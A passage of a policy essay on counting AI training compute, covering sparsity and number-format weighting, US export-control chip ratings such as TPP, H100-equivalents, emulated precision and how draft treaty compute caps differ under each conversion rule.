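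For 2:4 sparsity, counting performed operations very closely matches how much the model learns. With scattered zeros, this count overstates the training, but it gives a developer no reason to choose them. Counting only non-zero operations understates the training in all three rows, and the gap grows with the share of zeros. Under this rule, a developer at a cap could get about 2.5 times as much effective training by setting three-quarters of the parameters to zero, if it could afford the chip time.

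A model can also combine sparsity with short number formats. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, trained models with 30 to 200 million parameters on 100 tokens per parameter, using many such combinations, and found that the effective shares multiply. Frantar and colleagues give an effective share of 0.747 for a model with 4-bit parameters and activations, so a 4-bit model with 50% zeros should have an effective share of about 0.871 × 0.747 = 0.65. A rule that weights operations by bits and leaves out zeros would count such a run at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, about a fifth of that share.

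Multiplying the effective shares for sparsity and precision would let a regulator set one weight for each without testing every combination. The finding that the shares multiply holds less well at 2 bits, and the models were tiny by current standards. The shares also depend on the training method. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues raised the effective share by more than 20% at some levels of sparsity by changing which zeroed parameters continue to learn.

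### What idle experts are worth

Researchers usually compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that performs the same number of operations per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the mixture-of-experts model's advantage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the mixture-of-experts model needs. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they kept the operations per token constant and varied the number of experts, so the share of active experts ranged from 0.8% to 100%. The loss fell with every increase in the number of idle experts.

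For experts of about the most efficient size, their fitted law comes to roughly

advantage = (a + 0.016)^(−k), with k = 0.076 × log₁₀ C − 1.025

where a is the share of experts that are active and C is the compute budget. The table shows what this predicts.

| Experts active | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

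The runs behind the law used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the last column extrapolates more than 3,000-fold.

Tian and colleagues tested the law with one larger pair of models, both trained on a trillion tokens. The sparse model had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. The dense one had 6.1 billion, so it used 7.2 times as many operations. They report in the introduction that the sparse model ended with the lower loss, but in the section on training they report that its loss was still about 0.01 higher. If the second account is right and the loss was around 2, the method used above for NVFP4 lowers the sparse model's advantage to between 6.1 and 6.5. The law gives 6.5 for the sparse run's budget of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the test supports the law even if it doesn't quite support the headline figure of "over 7x".

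The sparse model also had a slightly higher average test score, 45.5 against 44.0, but results on individual tests varied widely. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, the sparse model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, while on one programming test the sparse model led by 16 points. A regulator worried about a particular ability therefore can't assume that the sparse model is better at it.

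According to Tian and colleagues, an earlier study by Ludziejewski and colleagues in 2024 found an advantage of more than 10. Tian and colleagues attribute this figure partly to sparser models and less careful tuning. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage shrinks beyond a certain scale, but they trained all their models on the same amount of data, and sparse models need more data to do well.

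A much larger set of experiments supports that explanation. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs with up to 6.6 billion total parameters, and compares each sparse model with a dense one that has the same number of active parameters. With 50 million or more active parameters, even poorly designed sparse models often outperformed dense ones, and adding idle experts continued to help when the experts had 128 times as many parameters as a token used. With 10 million active parameters, dense models always did better until the team supplied 20 times as much data, and with 20 million, until it supplied 5 times as much. The paper doesn't convert its results into dense compute, so they confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

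Researchers also disagree about whether the advantage grows with the budget. It does in the scaling law of Tian and colleagues, so no fixed multiplier could be right for both small and large runs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. The loss of sparse and dense models would then fall at the same rate, and the advantage would be the same at every budget.

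Idle parameters help a model less than active ones do. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares small models using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A dense model with 85 million parameters reached 29.4, better than every sparse model of the same total size, but used about 93 times as much active computation. A dense model that used only as much active computation as the sparse ones reached 34.5, and a sparse model overtook it after about 10,000 training steps.

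For DeepSeek-V3, the law of Tian and colleagues gives an advantage of about 12, so the model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training would equal about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of dense training. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B used almost exactly that much. DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that its model did much better than Meta's on multilingual, programming and mathematics tests. This comparison only weakly supports the law, because DeepSeek also had newer methods and different data, and DeepSeek-V3 is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the law.

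If the estimate is roughly right, the active parameter count as a measure of capability understates DeepSeek-V3's training by a factor of 12, while the total count overstates it by only half. The active count is still the right one for measuring chip use, as the H800 hours show. A compromise would count each idle parameter as a fixed fraction of an active one, but the fraction needed to match the dense equivalent is about 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.3 for the smaller model that Ant Group trained.

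## Rating different chips in one unit

The counting rules above apply to operations a developer has already performed, but a government that controls hardware sales must rate each chip or computer before anyone uses it. The United States has calculated such ratings since the 1990s because exporters need a licence to send powerful computers to certain countries.

American officials have used three conversion rules: Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in use by the mid-1990s; Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), from 2006; and Total Processing Performance (TPP), from 2023. The table shows how much one operation counts under each rule, with a 64-bit operation counted as 1.

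| Bits | CTP | APP | TPP | Equal counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

### Composite Theoretical Performance

CTP rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list as it stood in 2001, sets out the calculation. For floating-point work, the exporter took the rate R at which a processor could add or multiply, whichever was faster, and adjusted it for the number of bits:

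rating = R × (1/3 + bits/96)

The weight never falls below a third, however short the numbers are. Suppose a processor performs 1,000 million 64-bit operations per second, and its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. Its rating is 1,000 MTOPS at 64 bits, 1,333 at 32 and 2,000 at 16. The exporter had to use the highest rating, so adding fast arithmetic on short numbers could push a computer over the limit even if it got no faster at 64-bit work.

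The method also required exporters to ignore unusually short times for operations such as multiplying by 0 or 1, so a processor got no higher rating for doing these operations faster.

Processors that worked together counted for less than the sum of their ratings. If they had separate memories and fast links, the first counted in full, the next 31 at 75%, the next 32 at 60%, the next 192 at 45% and all others at 30%. A machine with 1,000 identical processors therefore had 353 times the rating of one processor. Computers connected only by an ordinary local network didn't count as one machine.

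Officials had to keep raising the limits as computers improved. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) let exporters ship machines rated up to 28,000 or 45,000 MTOPS, depending on the destination, without an individual licence. The president last raised the threshold in 2002, to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. That year the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) also raised a limit for single microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS.

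Raising the limits couldn't correct CTP's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the same office, since renamed, stopped using CTP to rate computers. Cheap processors had gained instructions for sound and video, which work on short numbers. Counting these operations overstated a computer's ability to do scientific calculations by up to a factor of two. CTP also rated clusters of ordinary processors similarly to specialised vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were more important for national security.

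The officials had considered simply counting processors, or including memory speed and the speed of the links between processors. They rejected these options because the terms were hard to define or because manufacturers would have had to reveal more confidential data. CTP remained in use for microprocessors, so for a time the US rated chips in one unit and the computers containing them in another.

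### Adjusted Peak Performance

APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). In 2006 the limit was 0.75 WT. A vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other computer at 2.5 trillion.

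The weights differ threefold between types of machine because officials wanted to account for how much of its peak each type achieved in practice. They based the weights on a standard equation-solving test and other applications, and called 0.3 a rough approximation. APP therefore includes a typical utilisation, but only for the kind of work the officials had in mind.

That work was scientific simulation. The 64-bit rule gives odd results for AI chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which comes to 20 WT. The H800 matches the H100 in the shorter formats used for AI training but performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 0.3 WT. By this measure, one H100 equals 67 H800s. A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero.

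In 2023 the control list still applied APP to computers, with the limit raised to 70 WT, and added TPP for AI chips. Officials had excluded short operations from the rating in 2006 because they inflated it. AI training relies on those operations, so the new rule had to count them again.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the US restricted exports of AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule a year later and defined TPP. The original rule had multiplied operations per second by bits, but companies complained that there were several ways to count the operations. The new definition is

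TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bits

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 in the formula counts each multiply-add as two operations. If the two inputs have different bit lengths, the longer one is used. If a chip has several processing units, its rating is the sum of their values. The exporter uses the peak rate for dense arithmetic, not the doubled rate for sparse arithmetic, and takes the highest result if number formats give different ones.

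A chip reaches the main limit of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The table applies the formula to two Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Format | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FP64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 4,992 |
| A100 | INT8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| H100 | FP64 | 67 | 4,288 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 |
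| H100 | FP8 | 1,978 | 15,824 |

Both chips double their speed when the bits fall from 16 to 8, so each chip has the same TPP in either format. An official can rate a chip without knowing which format the buyer will use. Counting every operation equally, regardless of its bits, would rate the H100 at 989 for 16-bit operations and 1,978 for 8-bit operations.

This agreement between formats depends on how the chipmaker divides the silicon among them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has peaks of about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4, which all give a TPP of 40,000. In its successor, Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia raised only the 4-bit peak, to 15,000 trillion, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The official rating is the highest of the three, so it rises by half, although the chip is no faster for training in 8 or 16 bits.

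The same control list has a lower tier, with much lighter restrictions, that counts all operations equally regardless of bit length. This tier begins at 8 trillion operations per second. An A100 reaches 39 times that rate in 16-bit arithmetic and 78 times in INT8.

### Chips built to the limits

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two limits. The first was 4,800 for the product of operations and bits. The second was a rate of data transfer to and from other chips, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. A company could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's connections to other chips, without reducing its computing speed.

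Nvidia did so with the A800 and the H800. The limits changed a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the new ones. The table gives Nvidia's specifications, with data rates in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer between chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
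| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

Slow connections between chips matter when thousands of them train one model, because the chips constantly exchange results. Developers can partly make up for this by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data or calculate while they wait. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on H800s. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the original rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

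The Bureau dropped the transfer limit and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, which covered the A800 and H800. To prevent companies from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones, it also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors.

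| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would fall in the upper tier. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each would have a TPP of 1,248, and none of these limits would apply. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which would cost money and slow the work.

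The H20 falls just outside both tiers. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is only 2.9 because it uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon. If it had delivered the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres, its density would have reached 3.2, putting it in the lower tier. The density limit thus gave Nvidia a reason to use a large piece of silicon and leave most of its arithmetic circuits switched off.

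The H20 is a much weaker chip for training. DeepSeek's training run, which took 2.8 million H800-hours, would have taken almost 19 million H20-hours at the same utilisation. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and TPP doesn't measure memory speed.

Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model produces text. To produce one token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory, but it performs only two operations with each. A model with 20 billion parameters in 16 bits takes up 40 gigabytes. An H100 can read that 84 times per second and an H20 100 times. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster for a single user, although its TPP is 85% lower. With many users at once, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, and beyond that the H100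 is far ahead.

These calculations leave out the memory that each user's text takes up, but they still show that no fixed conversion rate between the two chips suits both kinds of work. Training can also involve generating text, when a developer uses synthetic data.

Exporters can look up a chip's TPP in the maker's brochure, but a factory that makes chips to another company's design may not have one. The Bureau therefore gave factories a warning sign they can check themselves. If a factory receives an order from a restricted destination for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, it should assume that the product probably needs a licence unless it can establish otherwise.

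### The rules in 2026

The US government later also restricted memory speed. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar bandwidth. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory, is below both limits.

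With separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory speed, regulators don't have to decide how many operations a given memory speed is worth. Chipmakers also can't keep memory fast and comply by slowing only the arithmetic, as Nvidia did with the H20. In 2006 officials rejected measures that included memory speed as too hard to define, but AI chipmakers now advertise their chips' memory speed.

TPP was still in use in August 2026. The regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters, require licence applicants to add up the TPP of all the chips in each item. The sum treats chips as interchangeable and, unlike CTP, applies no discount for large numbers of them.

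The same text mentions TPP allocations for individual countries. These come from a January 2025 rule that would have limited many countries to 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Enforcement would have made TPP the unit of a cap, and buyers could have swapped one kind of chip for another within it. One Blackwell Ultra would have used as much of the allocation as 3.8 H100s, but it is only as fast as 2.5 H100s for 8-bit training. A country that wanted to train in 8 bits would have done better to buy the older Blackwell.

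### H100-equivalents

Researchers often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance. To convert another chip, they divide its peak by the H100's peak in the same number format, commonly 8-bit. The draft treaty on AI training also sets its limit for unmonitored sites in H100s. The table converts chips using their published dense peaks, in trillions of operations per second. The last column uses TPP instead.

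| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
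| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The choice of format makes no difference to the ratings of most of these chips. The exception among the 8-bit figures is Trainium3, because Amazon almost doubled the 8-bit speed of its previous chip but left the 16-bit speed nearly unchanged. A data centre with 100,000 Trainium3 chips has 68,000 H100-equivalents if the developer trains in 16 bits and 127,000 if it trains in 8 bits.

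The 8-bit column also mixes integer and floating-point arithmetic. The Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8, so its figure is for INT8, while the figures for Ironwood and the Trainium chips are for FP8. FP8 can represent a much wider range of values than INT8, which makes it easier to train with. The 910C may therefore be equivalent to less than 0.76 of an H100 in 8-bit training, though developers can still use its 16-bit arithmetic.

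All of these figures are for peak performance. If Huawei's chips reach 30% utilisation on a training run where H100s reach 40%, each Huawei chip is worth 0.57 of an H100 instead of 0.76. Utilisation depends on the software, the connections between chips and the model being trained, so it isn't a fixed property of the chip. For generating text, memory bandwidth would be a better basis for comparison, and an H20 would then count as 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15.

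People also use H100-equivalents to describe what inspectors could find. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. Newer chips do more computation per watt. If a Blackwell Ultra needs two kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site could hold 5,000 of them, or 12,500 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed and 19,000 by TPP. Satellites could still detect sites above 10 megawatts, but a site just below that threshold could contain up to about twice as much computing power as before.

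### Emulated precision

All these ratings assume that a chip works in the formats its designers built into it. Software can also combine several short operations to get the result of a long one. Someone who can multiply only single digits can still work out 37 × 42 by splitting both numbers:

37 × 42 = 30 × 40 + 30 × 2 + 7 × 40 + 7 × 2 = 1,554

Multiplying two two-digit numbers one digit at a time takes four small multiplications and some additions. A computer can do the same with groups of bits. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, and an INT8 number has room for seven bits and a sign, so the software splits each FP64 number into eight pieces. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other takes 64 multiplications, but many of the products are too small to affect the result, and leaving them out reduces the total to 36. Programmers use a version of this method, the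 Ozaki scheme, to multiply large tables of numbers. If the numbers in a row differ greatly in size, they need more pieces.

Emulation can be faster than the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic. Blackwell performs about 40 trillion FP64 operations per second but 5,000 trillion in INT8. At 36 INT8 operations per emulated FP64 operation, that is 139 trillion emulated operations per second, before subtracting the time spent splitting and recombining the numbers. APP includes only the 40 trillion. A chip with no FP64 arithmetic would have an APP of zero but could still run, by emulation, the simulations that APP is meant to control.

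For anyone counting operations, it is unclear what one emulated multiplication should count as:

| Rule | One FP64 multiplication | The same multiplication in INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 36 |
| Bit-weighted counting, in bits | 64 | 288 |
| Floating-point operations only | 1 | 0 |

The last row leaves out the few floating-point steps that restore the scale of the result. A regulator could count the multiplication the programmer asked for, which is 1 in every case. But the total would then no longer show how long the chip was busy, and an inspector who could see only the chip's activity could not check it.

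AI developers have little use for FP64, but emulation also works for shorter formats. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits, which fit into two INT8 pieces, so one FP16 multiplication takes three INT8 multiplications, or four if the software keeps the smallest product. A developer who trained this way would perform three or four times as many operations for nearly the same model. Nobody would do this to get around a cap that counts all operations equally, because the extra operations would count toward the limit.

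Emulation would help someone get around a restriction on formats. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on a chip's speed and precision. Suppose a regulator had an H100's 16-bit arithmetic switched off but left INT8 available for running finished models. The chip could still emulate about 660 trillion FP16 operations per second, two-thirds of its original speed, using three INT8 multiplications for each. To prevent this, the regulator would have to limit the INT8 rate as well.

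## What the same compute cap permits under different conversion rules

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The *Summary* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026 gives the same limit. How much training that limit permits depends on the number format and the weight given to each operation.

### How long 16 H100s would take

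Outside monitored facilities, the draft allows clusters of at most 16 H100s. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the institute estimates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might detect it. MIRI gives no number format or utilisation there, but the figure matches the H100's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second, with no time lost:

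16 × 990 trillion × 86,400 seconds = 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP per day

10^24 ÷ (1.37 × 10^21) = 730 days

No cluster runs at its peak for two years, but in the notes to the treaty, Scher and colleagues get the same figure from more realistic assumptions, FP8 at 50% utilisation. FP8 doubles the peak, and running at 50% utilisation cancels the doubling. The table shows how many days the cluster needs under other assumptions.

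| Utilisation | 16-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 731 | 365 |
| 50% | 1,461 | 731 |
| 40% | 1,827 | 913 |

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark assumes 40% utilization for an efficient training run. At that rate, the 16 chips would need five years in 16-bit precision and two and a half in FP8.

Newer chips could reach 10^24 FLOP sooner, because the draft uses a different conversion rule for hardware. It rates chips by TPP, the bit-weighted unit from the American export rules. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,440, and six of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at 40,000 each, stay below that. Together the six can perform 60,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 482 days. The draft counts an FP4 operation as at least one full operation in its limit on training runs, but as a quarter of a 16-bit operation in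 its limit on clusters.

### Four rules for one cap

Suppose a developer performs every operation in one format. If an operation in that format has a weight of w and contributes v times as much to training as a 16-bit operation, the cap permits 10^24 ÷ w operations, which are worth

10^24 × v ÷ w

operations in 16 bits. A developer that wants the most capable model will choose the format with the highest ratio of v to w.

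The table uses a value of 0.9 16-bit operations for each FP8 operation and 0.8 for each FP4 operation, in line with estimates from Nvidia's large training runs. Under the chip-hours rule, the cap is 278,000 Blackwell chip-hours, enough for 10^24 BF16 operations at 40% utilisation. Each cell gives the number of operations allowed, then their equivalent in 16-bit operations, both in units of 10^24.

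| Rule | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | A developer at the cap gains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.8 | Longer formats and uncounted work |
| Bit-weighted counting | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1.8 | 4 / 3.2 | FP4 |
| Measured effect | 1 / 1 | 1.1 / 1 | 1.25 / 1 | Better training methods for short formats |
| Chip-hours | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1.8 | 4 / 3.2 | FP4, faster chips and higher utilisation |

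At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10^24 operations are enough to train a dense model with 91 billion parameters. An allowance equivalent to 3.2 × 10^24 operations is enough for a model with 163 billion.

Without a cap, a developer uses FP8 to save chip time. If a cap counts operations in all formats equally, a developer at the cap has a reason to use BF16 instead, because it gives 11% more training than FP8 for the same count. At the $2 per H100-hour that Clark assumes, 10^24 operations would cost about $0.7 million in FP8 and $1.4 million in 16 bits. He adds 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brings the FP8 figure close to MIRI's estimate of $1 million. The difference would be small for a company that can afford a run a hundred times as large, so the cap would lead it to use twice the chip time and more electricity for a slightly better model.

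Using more than 16 bits per operation brings almost no benefit, and the draft discourages it by taking the higher of its two counts. If the FP16-equivalent count is proportional to the number of bits, a b-bit operation counts as b/16 or 1, whichever is higher, so an FP32 operation counts as two.

Leaving work uncounted allows much larger gains. If idle experts are not counted, the scaling law of Tian and colleagues implies that a mixture-of-experts model at the cap could match a dense model trained with 5 to 20 times as much compute, although this extrapolates far beyond their experiments. A developer can also use what Casper and colleagues call a "distillation loophole", training a model on a stronger model's outputs without counting the compute that went into the stronger model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, which provided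 some of its training data.

The draft treaty may have this loophole too. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which doesn't obviously include generating text with a finished model. It also lets people keep using models that developers trained above the limit before the treaty. But a developer has to show inspectors all its code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors could therefore refuse a run that relied on such text, even if its FLOP count was within the limit.

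Under bit-weighted counting, switching from BF16 to FP4 gives a developer a 3.2-fold advantage. This is about equal to a year of progress in training methods, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability roughly threefold, according to a 2024 estimate that MIRI cites. The treaty would also restrict research on better methods, so a developer could keep the advantage from FP4 for years while other ways to improve were blocked.

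Weighting by measured effect removes the incentive to prefer any format, but only while the measurements are current. If governments had given FP4 a weight of 0.19 in 2024, based on the best scaling law of the time, the cap would permit 5.3 × 10^24 FP4 operations. With newer methods, these would be equivalent to 4.2 × 10^24 16-bit operations, more than under bit-weighted counting. The companies with the best data on short formats would also have a reason to publish disappointing results and keep good ones secret, because a lower measured effect would give those formats a lower weight.

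Chip-hours are the easiest of the four to check, but they leave the most room for substitution. In the same 278,000 hours, the Blackwell Ultra, with its faster FP4 arithmetic, could perform 6 × 10^24 FP4 operations, while an H100 could perform 0.4 × 10^24 16-bit operations. A regulator could correct for this by weighting each chip's hours, as Dean and Larsen's plan would require. Even then, a developer that raised its utilisation from 40% to 60% would get 50% more training from the same hours.

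### Limits in other proposals

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP but defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and doesn't explain how to convert other formats. If operations are converted in proportion to their bits, this cap permits 2 × 10^24 operations in BF16 and 8 × 10^24 in FP4, eight times as many FP4 operations as the newer draft allows. Read literally, the definition excludes BF16 and FP4, so most modern training runs would hardly count toward the cap.

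Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several newer proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Some proposals also limit the speed of a computing cluster.

| Proposal | Banned above, FLOP | Licence or monitoring above, FLOP | Banned above, FLOP/s | Licence or monitoring above, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
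| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

A limit on speed must also specify a number format. A speed of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s in 16 bits but 5,000 in FP8. Dividing a limit on total FLOP by a limit on speed gives the shortest time in which a legal cluster could reach the total. This is about three years for the two limits in *A Narrow Path* and 116 days for those in *Keep the Future Human*.

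Low limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about ten months in 16-bit precision, or five in FP8. Reaching 10^27 would take 10,000 H100s about four years even in FP8, and satellites can usually detect a site of that size unless its owner hides it.

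### Where the comparison with greenhouse gases breaks down

Companies adapt to whatever a unit counts, as did the plants that earned HFC-23 credits and the makers of chips for the Chinese market. In both fields, the right weight also depends on what the unit is meant to represent. But a cap on training compute differs from a climate target in several ways that affect how much the weights matter.

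A tonne of methane has the same effect whoever emits it, but the effect of an operation depends on the developer's skill and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, 10^24 operations will achieve two years from now what takes 9 × 10^24 today. The strength of CO2 also changed between 1990 and 2021, but only by a quarter and equally for every emitter.

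What a cap permits also depends on which stages of development it covers. Erben and colleagues write that capability is now less closely linked to compute in the main training run, because developers gain more from later training and from letting finished models reason for longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one below the amount developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would still get better. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as compute. Changing the weights for number formats would not prevent those improvements.

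The limit itself is also much more uncertain for AI training than for greenhouse gases. The two conversion problems are similar in size, since methane's weight changes about threefold between the two usual time horizons and an FP4 operation's weight changes fourfold between equal and bit-weighted counting. But the thresholds in proposed training bans run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Governments disagree about climate targets too, but scientists can estimate how much warming a given total of emissions will cause, while MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous system. Better weights can't make a limit safe if it is a hundred times too high, though they can prevent one developer from getting three times as much training as another under the same limit.

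Companies and countries trade emissions, but nobody yet trades training budgets. The draft treaty limits each run separately, so a company that uses 10^23 FLOP can't sell the other nine-tenths of its allowance. The weights affect how a developer designs a run, but unlike methane's weight, they don't move money between industries or countries. Nobody earns credits for avoiding operations, so nobody has a reason to plan wasteful runs just to cancel them. This would change if governments gave each country a total compute budget that companies could buy and sell.

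### Possible remedies

A developer could report two totals, one that counts all operations equally and one that weights them by bits. For a run of 2 × 10^24 FP4 operations, the totals would be 2 × 10^24 and 0.5 × 10^24. As with GWP20 and GWP100, reporting both is informative, but it doesn't settle whether the run is legal under a cap of 10^24. If both totals have to stay below the cap, only the higher one matters, as in the draft treaty.

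Reporting the number of operations in each format would be more useful, because a regulator could then apply any set of weights, including ones adopted later. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports of this kind for each activity in a project, though not specifically for number formats. They acknowledge that detailed accounting burdens companies and could expose sensitive information. That objection is weaker for runs above 10^22 FLOP under the draft treaty, since inspectors would see the code anyway.

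Separate limits work less well for number formats than for gases, because operations in different formats can all improve the same model, whereas methane and CO2 mostly come from different activities. A developer allowed 10^24 operations in each of BF16, FP8 and FP4 could use all three allowances on one model and get training worth 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

Separate limits make more sense for different stages of training. The draft treaty caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones, because developers have already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24. But the ten-to-one ratio is a guess, as Scher and colleagues say of many of their numbers. The definition also applies to a single run, so regulators would need to decide whether to add together the compute from several runs on the same model.

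Casper and colleagues recommend independent thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a law's requirements. A developer that pays people to write training data spends a lot of money but uses no compute, while one that generates the data with a model uses a lot of compute but spends little money. A developer that buys services from another company knows the price but may not know how much compute they took. A developer that cuts back on either cost or compute may still cross the threshold for the other.

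But a cost threshold has its own conversion rule, the market price. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations in 16 bits and twice as many in FP8. If the price halves, both amounts double. A state-backed laboratory could also pay an artificially low price for its chips. Casper and colleagues want each threshold to act as a failsafe for the other. In favour of the compute threshold, they argue that devices may use different amounts of power for the same computation but "the compute is unambiguous". But the operation count can also depend on the chip. A chip that skips zeros performs fewer operations than one that multiplies them, and a chip that emulates a long format performs many more than one with circuits for it.

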